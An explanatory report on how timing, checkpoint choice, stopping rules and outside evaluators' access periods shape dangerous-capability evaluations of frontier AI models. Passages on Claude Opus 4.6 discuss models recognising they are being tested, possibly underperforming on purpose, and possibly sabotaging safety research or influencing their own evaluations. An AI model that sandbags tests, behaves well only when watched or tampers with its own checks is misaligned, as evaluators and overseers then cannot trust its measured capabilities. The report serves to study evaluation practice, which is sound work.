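# Timing, stopping and checkpoint choice in dangerous-capability evaluation reports

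## What is tested, when, and on which version of a model

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or carry out the harm itself. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one, sometimes with help from outside bodies, and publish the results in a document called a system card or model card. Governments, customers and researchers rely heavily on that document because few of them can test the model before release.

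The results of a dangerous-capability evaluation depend partly on the model and partly on how the developer organised the testing. The developer usually decides when to run the tests, which saved version of the model to test, and when to stop trying to get better performance from it. Readers of the evaluation report often cannot see these decisions. Specialists disagree about who should make them and by what rule. Some would leave them to the developer. Others want outside evaluators to have a guaranteed period with the version that will be released, or want the developer to set and file a schedule before testing begins, or want assessments to happen independently of releases.

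### From training to release

A large language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the developer sets these weights by having the network repeatedly predict text from an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It lists web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as that model's pretraining data.

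In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the network further so that it behaves as an assistant, answers in the intended manner and refuses certain requests. This stage can also add abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. A version from halfway through post-training may therefore lack skills that the finished model has.

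Developers save a model's weights at various points during training. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. A near-final checkpoint is close to the version the public will get, but the developer trains it further before release.

For testing, developers also train a helpful-only version of a model to comply with requests, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it has the relevant knowledge. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on running a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so Anthropic could measure ability only in the helpful-only version, which fell well below what an autonomous operation would need. Anthropic found that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but thought the effect too small to change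 its conclusions.

Before releasing a model to customers, developers often use it within their own company, which is called internal deployment. During prerelease testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Whether this early use matters for safety depends on the danger in question. An amateur criminal can misuse a model only once it is widely available, but a model can do damage before release if it takes unanticipated actions of its own or a hostile state steals its weights.

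### What the tests measure

Evaluations differ considerably in the time and resources they need and in what they can establish. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice. The quickest method, which takes days, compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm. For example, if novices fail at biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skill, staff test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of a realistic but safe imitation of an attack, some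 with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare success rates. Simulations give the most direct evidence, but they need so many resources that developers may not be able to run one for every model.

In Anthropic's biological tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that ask a model to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. When asked to design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Biology experts who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the sort a world-leading expert could offer.

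The developer then compares this evidence with a threshold, a level of capability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. It rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and two months later described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

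"Falls short of CB-2" is a rule-out claim, a statement that a model lacks a capability or is below a danger threshold. No formula produces it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next Claude model, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have put it there. Readers who do not know where the threshold is also cannot work out whether a later version of the model, or another week of effort, might have put the model over it.

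### Elicitation, and who does the testing

A model's first score on a task is rarely its best, and elicitation is the work of getting closer to that best score. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the institute's methods: rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and building scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. The institute says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might achieve. Elicitation can also inflate a score if staff tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

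The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. A score therefore depends on both the model and the elicitation budget (the staff time, computing and attempts used to get the score). OpenAI partly addresses this by plotting GPT-5.6's results against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does on a problem, which shows differences that a single score would hide.

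Developers do most of this testing themselves. Third-party evaluators, such as the AI Security Institute or the research group METR, also test some models, and they are valuable largely because they are independent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such testing, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

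Developers usually publish the results in a system card on release day. They can update the card later. For example, OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and added further test results on 3 August. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, each covering all its models.

### An invented model

An invented example makes these choices easier to follow. A developer saves four checkpoints, A to D, of a model called Larch before releasing it in April 2027.

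| Date (2027) | Event | Version | Choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Pretraining ends | Pretrained model | |
| 1 February | Staff run the first dangerous-capability tests | Checkpoint A, with a helpful-only version | When to test |
| 15 February | Internal use begins | Checkpoint A | |
| 8 March | Outside testers get access | Checkpoint B | Which checkpoint |
| 22 March | Staff start the last round of tests | Checkpoint C (near-final) | Which checkpoint |
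| 2 April | Testing ends | Checkpoint C | When to stop |
| 12 April | Release; the developer publishes the system card | Checkpoint D | |

If the developer had delayed the February tests until March, its staff would have spent several weeks working with a model that nobody had checked. But early benchmark results may not be very informative if the model has had hardly any post-training. The AI Security Institute would ideally test a model at intervals throughout its life: when it outperforms the previous best model, when the developer gives it new tools, and when outsiders find better ways to elicit its capabilities. Each of these is a trigger point, an event after which a new evaluation is due.

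In this example, nobody tests version D for dangerous capabilities. The developer gives outside testers 25 days to test B, and uses C for its own last round of tests. This does no harm if the training between C and D adds little. Anthropic describes a fuller practice, in which it tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. However, some of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier helpful-only version.

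The developer also decides when to stop testing. Suppose it has a suite of 40 computer-intrusion tasks and has declared that a model crosses its cyber threshold by solving 20 of them. On 22 March, checkpoint C solves 13. After staff improve its tools it solves 16, and after another week of attempts, 18. They stop testing on 2 April, and the card lists Larch's score as 18 out of 40, below the threshold.

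### Why the error to fear is a missed danger

A company that tests a new drug hopes to find an effect, because it can sell a drug that works. Regulators therefore worry most about false positives, and many of the rules for trials, such as naming the main outcome in advance, keep a company from searching its data until chance supplies a good result. With dangerous capabilities the interest runs the other way. The developer gains from finding nothing, and the error to fear is a danger that the tests missed. (Drug trials contain something similar in the search for side effects, where the company also does better if it finds none.)

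A developer loses money and customers when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. OpenAI estimated that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6's flagship version blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that the safeguards can also get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a group of testers at first.

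The logic of the tests makes this incentive harder to resist. One clear success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that this version did not display it with this much effort. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results from threat simulations because they may reflect a weak experiment or too few participants. A developer who wants a negative result can get one without falsifying anything, simply by trying less hard.

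The strength of this incentive varies. It is weaker for skills that customers pay for, such as finding software flaws, and it doesn't decide every case, since both companies have announced that models reached thresholds. It probably also weakens once a developer has accepted that a threshold was reached and built the safeguards for it. Anthropic writes that it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. The incentive should be strongest just below the next threshold, where a positive finding would bring new burdens. Rule-out claims such as "not CB-2" concern that region.

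### Three histories behind one score

Larch's 18 out of 40 could have come about in several ways.

The head of testing may have watched the count climb from 13 to 16 to 18, guessed that another week would bring it to 20, and stopped testing. That would be selection, because the decision to stop depended on the result. It is also selection if the developer tests checkpoints B and C, gets 21 from one and 18 from the other, and reports only the 18.

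Or perhaps the staff wanted to continue testing but could not, because management had fixed the release for 12 April and the card took ten days to write. The AI Security Institute calls rigorous testing to tight timelines "a key challenge", particularly before deployment, and its most intensive tests can take several weeks.

The staff may also have decided in early March, before they had any results, to spend eleven days on elicitation because scores for their previous model had stopped rising within eleven days. That would be a sensible decision, but the card doesn't mention it.

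The card reports the same figure in all three histories, and in each of them Larch's real ability may be 20 or more. If the developer ran out of time, or made a reasonable plan and did not disclose it, a reader who learned the budget could judge how much further effort might have added. Under selection, knowing the budget doesn't allow that judgment, because the developer stops just when the score is about to cross the line. Only selection is a form of cherry-picking, and it would be unfair to infer it from a lack of disclosure.

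Disclosure is most useful when a choice is reasonable but would otherwise go unreported. Anthropic changed the software behind its virology questions before testing Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old version and 0.55 under the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed. Anthropic considered the differences too small to matter for CB-1, and readers can judge that because it published both sets of figures.

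In practice, a constraint on testing time can be hard to distinguish from a choice. Developers set their own release dates, so a company that postpones a launch to fix a disappointing product but never to finish a safety test has chosen to limit its testing time, even if the limit looks like a constraint from outside. Decisions based on results are also not always selective in a harmful way. The AI Security Institute begins with quick automated tests and moves to slower, more thorough ones if the quick tests find something concerning or surprising. This rule, which the institute set in advance, leads to more testing when danger seems closer. The weakness is that a quick test could wrongly find nothing, and the slower tests would then never begin. The institute considers the reliability of its quick tests an open scientific question.

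## The developers' case for deciding timing as they go

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work in much the same way as the AI Security Institute. They run quick tests often, and spend weeks of specialist effort on a model only when those tests, or something else about the model, suggest that it is well ahead of the last one they examined closely. Their early policies set numerical thresholds for this, such as a multiple of training compute or a number of months. They have since removed most of these numbers and now decide the timing themselves. Some of their reasons come from trying to keep to a timetable.

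### Why a timetable fits training badly

Anthropic described practical difficulties with testing in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing catastrophic risks. Models come in discrete sizes, testing one in the middle of training takes effort, and a serious test takes a long time because staff will probably have to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) first. If a developer sets a March test date in January, the model may be only half-trained by then, or a failed training run may have left nothing new to test.

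Developers also train more models than they release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explained that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it never means to release. Giving each version the full set of expert tests would take the few specialists who run them away from the models that customers will use. It seems more sensible to use quick automated tests to choose which models get that attention. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed staff, for example, to give a model a simple multiple-choice test for a risk and run a thorough one only if it scored highly.

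Tests also go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests may miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A developer that commits to a list of tests a year ahead may run some that no longer separate a dangerous model from a safe one.

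Much of this depends on whether the quick scores track the dangerous abilities, as with the AI Security Institute's staged testing. Anthropic partly addressed this concern in its later rules by taking the quick scores from risk-relevant subjects.

### Effective compute and the safety buffer

The numbers in the early rules were mostly multiples of effective compute. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It understates progress because developers also find methods that get more out of each operation. Effective compute counts both the amount of arithmetic and the efficiency of the methods. If a developer trains a new model with 3 times the compute of the old one, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, the new model has 9 times the effective compute.

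The developer can't measure a method's efficiency directly, so it infers efficiency from performance. It first plots how the error of models built with the old methods falls as compute rises. One common measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model predicts unseen text badly. The developer then uses this curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. If the old model took *C* compute, and matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 4*C*, effective compute has grown by a factor of 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives essentially this definition, with a plan to measure performance on a weighted mix of relevant material such as coding and science. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

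This definition compares pretrained models, so it leaves out what a model gains from later fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools. Anthropic had no measure for those gains, so it counted them in months.

In the 2023 version, Anthropic tested after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and aimed for its tests to raise an alarm 6-fold below the level at which the capability it feared would appear. Suppose the alarm goes off at an effective compute of *E* and the danger begins at 6*E*. A model just short of *E* passes, and by the next test it has grown to just short of 4*E*, which sets off the alarm before the model reaches 6*E*. Training can continue during the tests as long as effective compute grows by less than another factor of 1.5.

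The scheme works only if Anthropic can place the alarm that far below the danger, and it later decided it could not do so with confidence.

### How the triggers changed

| Framework | When new testing or assessment is due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | After every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every 3 months |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After a 4x increase in effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements |
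| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No compute or time trigger for tests; a risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some models |
| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) | After more than a 2x increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough, and otherwise as often as needed to catch a non-trivial change |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | For a new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
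| Google DeepMind, version 1 (May 2024) | Aim: after every 6x increase in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 (February 2025) | Regularly, and for models that may show an exceptional increase in capability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | At the first external release of a new frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a "material" increase in performance |

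All three companies first used a multiple of effective compute as a trigger for testing and later dropped it. Their multiples (2, 4 and 6) differed enough to suggest that none of the companies had a firm basis for its figure.

OpenAI's rule now depends on what the company plans to deploy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on severe risks, also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier, and incremental updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI runs automated tests first, after deciding what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and can follow up with slower work by experts. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as clearer operational guidance on how the company evaluates models. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document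 to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework ties assessment to model releases, as OpenAI's mostly does, and exempts small updates. This is a firmer trigger than "regularly", the word used in the second version, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model. However, they can't tell whether an update was "material", a term with no numerical threshold.

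Anthropic's 2024 revision is more mixed. It doubled the calendar interval from 3 months to 6. It also dropped the 6-fold buffer and a rule that staff should use 1% of compute for elicitation, reasoning that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Informal forecasts replaced the buffer, estimating how much the results might rise with further training and elicitation. The revision kept the 4-fold trigger, which still limited how much a model could grow between thorough tests. Without the buffer, however, the trigger no longer implied anything about how close to danger the model was when that growth began.

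The second generation of Anthropic's policy was stricter in other respects. Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Staff had to test versions without safety training and consider what an attacker could add with better tools or fine-tuning. Ideally, staff would finish this work and the company would decide within about a month of the trigger. The policy required no further testing for a model below the trigger, but the executive in charge of the policy could order it.

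### A missed interval

In the 15 October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original rules and admitted that its most recent evaluations had finished 3 days after the 3-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation and had produced better evaluations, and that it was extending the interval to 6 months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also said the 3-month interval had led staff to test frequently when they could have been testing more comprehensively and improving their methods.

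The same entry lists other lapses. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one subject, staff had not designed the tests to establish the 6-fold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better.

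This is useful evidence for the developers' case, because Anthropic had committed to a timetable and found that it made its tests worse. But it is one company's account of itself, and an overrun of 3 days is a weak reason for adding 3 months. Anthropic could have kept the interval and allowed short extensions with a published explanation, or hired more testers. The admission also weakens the case for discretion in one way, because a developer that can lengthen testing to get a better measurement can also shorten it.

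It is also hard to imagine a similar admission under the newer rules, because "regularly" doesn't set a date that a company could miss by 3 days, as a 3-month deadline does.

### Reports on a calendar

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy so that the regular schedule now applies to risk reports, which it publishes every 3 to 6 months. In each report, Anthropic weighs the capabilities of all the models it has released, and some it uses only internally, together with the safeguards around them. It still publishes system cards with new models.

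Anthropic had been moving this way for a while. In the same log, it wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that the judgment had become "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic similarly writes that it cannot say in detail ahead of time which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers should instead argue the case for safety as a whole.

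Under Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, each report describes the situation as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model if it releases one that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research.

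Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards, which was easier if staff did not have to add very recent developments at short notice. The rule affected the required scope almost at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between those dates. The report did cover Model 2, which the company never meant to sell but which Axios noted staff were using heavily for coding. A system card would not normally have covered such a model.

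As a timing rule, the periodic report improves on the old triggers by requiring Anthropic to publish at least twice a year, even if it releases nothing. But it is worse in that the policy requires evaluations of each model the report covers without limiting the age of the results or fixing the checkpoint or elicitation budget. The 30-day clock for an internal model starts when Anthropic makes its own determination, rather than on the first day of use. Without that determination, if a model enters internal use just after a coverage date, about 7 months could pass before the next report, and that report need not include the model.

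Reactions to the rewrite depended largely on how much people thought the old promises had been worth. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, though readers easily got the impression that the company had bound itself. The research organisation GovAI took a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that one of them, Anthropic's February report, did not adequately support its conclusion on that risk.

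### The argument from equivalence

Whatever the trigger, a developer has to decide how to handle training after the main tests. In the invented Larch example, staff tested checkpoint C and released checkpoint D. Developers who defend this practice argue roughly as follows.

1. Staff tested C thoroughly and found it below the threshold.
2. D comes from the same pretrained model as C, and differs only by some later training.
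3. That training was minor, so D can do little that C could not.
4. D is therefore also below the threshold, and a full retest would only delay the release.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the word "minor" alone. The developer needs C's score to stay below the threshold after adding the points that better elicitation would have found and the points that later training added. Larch solved 18 tasks against a threshold of 20, so these two additions can total at most 1 task. If C had solved 6, they could total up to 13. The argument may therefore be quite safe for a weaker model and nearly worthless for a stronger one, even if both had the same late training.

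The pretrained model that C and D share is reassuring only if pretraining supplies the model's abilities and later training merely brings them out. In that case, good elicitation on C has already brought out most of what D can do. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to requiring such elicitation, because it counted a model as dangerous if further post-training, at less than 1% of the total training cost, would make it so. A developer that had tested C to that standard could make a strong case for releasing D untested, provided that the training between C and D also stayed under 1%. But if late training teaches the model something new, such as how to recover from its own mistakes during a long intrusion, the shared pretrained model offers little reassurance, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

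The late training must also be minor in the subject being tested. A short course of training on security software might barely change a model's general scores but add several solved tasks to Larch's total. The model's surroundings must stay the same too. If customers get a tool that the testers did not have, the old result may no longer hold, even though the weights are unchanged.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer releases a series of updates, each a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute, and compares each only with the one before. No single update comes near a 4-fold trigger, but effective compute has grown 3.8-fold after four updates and 5.4-fold after five. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this by comparing each model with the last one that had been comprehensively tested, so the fifth update would have triggered a new round of testing. Any developer that relies on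 equivalence needs a fixed reference point like this.

A developer can easily check part of the argument by running its automated tests on both versions. This would catch a large jump but is less useful for confirming a narrow margin. If we treat Larch's 40 tasks as a random sample of possible tasks, a score of 18 has a standard error of about 3 tasks, which is more than its distance from the threshold.

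### Acting as if the threshold had been passed

Developers can also answer doubts about timing by applying stricter safeguards when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is known as precautionary classification. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would by default treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that this might go on for a substantial period, with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold but that it could not show were far enough below one.

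On 7 August 2026, OpenAI similarly announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. The definite Critical rating came about a month later. OpenAI could act without waiting for proof, and another month of testing to settle the exact score would have added little to the August decision.

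Once the stricter safeguards are in place, it matters much less whether staff underestimated the model by a few points, tested a checkpoint from the week before or stopped elicitation early. If Larch's developer applied the safeguards meant for 20 solved tasks, nobody would need to know whether the true figure was 18 or 23. However, harmless users may face restrictions on a model that was below the threshold all along.

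A developer that takes precautions at one threshold still has to show that its model is below the next. Suppose Larch's developer has a second threshold at 32 tasks. The same choices about checkpoints and stopping would affect its claim that Larch is below 32. Anthropic's 2025 policy accordingly called for a follow-up assessment against the next level whenever Anthropic raised its safeguards. Limits on customers also don't address a model's use inside the company. Larch had been in use there since 15 February, weeks before anyone saw a score of 18.

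The most serious gap is that precaution applies only when the developer is in doubt. A developer that tests too early or with too little effort may get low scores, feel sure of them and never consider the stricter safeguards. The people who chose the timing also decide whether the result is doubtful. Anthropic's default at least established how doubtful cases would be decided, but version 3.4 of its policy no longer contains it. The company now commits to discussing in its risk reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold.

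## The evaluators' case for a guaranteed period with the model that ships

Outside evaluators can question a result that the developer felt sure of, because they did not choose the test dates and have less to gain from an early release. But the developer decides how long they have the model, what they may do with it and which checkpoint they get. A few days of testing an early checkpoint may add little to the developer's own tests. Several evaluators, and researchers who study their work, therefore want a minimum testing period, adequate access and the version that the public will use. They also want developers to report all three, so that readers can distinguish a month's work on the final model from a hurried look at an earlier one.

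In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can try ordinary prompts, public benchmarks and familiar ways around the safeguards, and will probably find the obvious vulnerabilities. But they usually lack the time to design a test for the particular model, build scaffolding for it or rerun a test that failed. With longer access they can do all of this, repeat tasks often enough to get reliable estimates, and perhaps find capabilities that a short search would miss. The developer can benefit too, because evaluators who have time to repeat an alarming test are less likely to overstate a danger.

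Sustained access to one fixed version also makes it harder for a developer to select favourable results. If an outsider could rerun the 40 intrusion tasks on Larch's checkpoint C, the developer would gain little by stopping at a score of 18, because the outsider could keep testing to see whether it reached 20.

Time alone is not enough, though. Larch's outside testers had 20 working days, longer than most evaluators get, but they spent them on checkpoint B and so could not find any skill that later training added.

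### Access periods since 2024

Developers and evaluators disclose these periods irregularly, in system cards and evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles these disclosures up to April 2026. An AI model researched this compilation, and a person spot-checked and corrected it, so its entries need some caution. In the table below, the details of testing on Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card, and the upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues. Everything else comes from the compilation, which mostly quotes system cards and METR's reports. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation. A dash means these sources give no detail.

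| Model and release | Evaluator | Access before release | Time spent testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | External groups | "A number of weeks" | – | February 2024 checkpoint |
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | – | Various snapshots |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | METR | From 3 September | 6 days | – |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier checkpoint |
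| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | – | Mostly a single week | – |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | – | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | First checkpoint on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | AI Security Institute | From 22 September | Less than a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November |
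| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | AI Security Institute | From 13 November | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | AI Security Institute | – | 3 working days | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | – | Early checkpoint, then another on 26 January |
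| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | – | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

Since the start of 2025, the disclosed access periods have mostly run from a few days to three weeks. The longest was METR's access to GPT-5 for the four weeks before release, which contained exactly 20 working days, although METR spent only three weeks on the evaluation. The GPT-4o period was longer, but it covers red-teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) who saw a series of snapshots. These figures do not establish a trend, because developers have had many other models tested externally without disclosing for how long.

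Days of access and days of work can differ considerably. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week, but red-teaming may have taken only two or three days. The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days and METR counted calendar weeks, but readers have to guess whether they did. Neither days of access nor days of work accounts for staffing, so a week's work by one person looks the same in the table as a week's work by ten.

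Where the table gives a version, it is a checkpoint from before release. Other versions can be hard to determine. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic does not specify in the card which version CAISI had. It notes that results refer to the final version unless it specifies otherwise, but also that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. The AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

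### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or pursue aims that their developers did not intend. According to the system card, Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight full working days before the launch. The card doesn't record how many of those days Apollo used.

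In preliminary testing, Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being tested. This made the good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage". The card includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, which ends by warning that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

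The AI Security Institute did report findings on the same model, after 3 working days. It tested the narrower question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if the developer used it internally, and found no instances of this. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. The institute warned that this awareness complicated its results and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. The two evaluators met a similar problem, but the institute reported a limited result with caveats, while the other evaluator thought its evidence did not support a result at all.

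*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's outcome as a procedural footnote when it should have caused alarm. "Buried" seems unfair, since the outcome has its own heading in the card and Anthropic says plainly that the work was inconclusive. But the post is right that the missing assessment had no visible effect on the release.

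A guaranteed month might not have produced an assessment. Apollo did not state how long its experiments would take, and evaluators do not yet have a reliable way to test a model that knows it is being tested. This is less of a problem for tests of a model's capabilities than for tests of its inclinations, which Apollo was studying, but a model that recognises a capability test may also underperform on purpose. The case does show that a short period can end with no result, which a reader could easily mistake for a favourable one. Apollo prevented that mistake by insisting on a plain statement.

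Anthropic disclosed that its own staff had also worked "under time pressure", relying heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the model's evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but expected the problem to grow if development schedules stayed tight.

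### What counts as adequate access

Evaluators who can only type questions to a model and read its answers may learn little about it, even in a month. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Black-box access lets evaluators send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on their own data. These additions save time. To find out how often a model would give a dangerous answer, an evaluator with black-box access has to ask the same question many times and count, while one who can see the probabilities can estimate the rate far more directly. White-box access opens up everything inside the model, including its activations (the values it computes while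 processing a query), so evaluators can look for knowledge that the model has but does not express.

A developer might share information about training data, the tools and settings of the released product, its own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
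| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and the option to switch off safety filters | Mostly basic, such as the system prompt (standing instructions) and brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds product settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
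| AL3 | Adds full white-box access | Adds full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

A developer can partly make up for a short period by giving deeper access or better information, because evaluators then need fewer samples and less time to understand the results. But evaluators with only a week cannot read hundreds of pages of internal reports, and some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside, however long they search.

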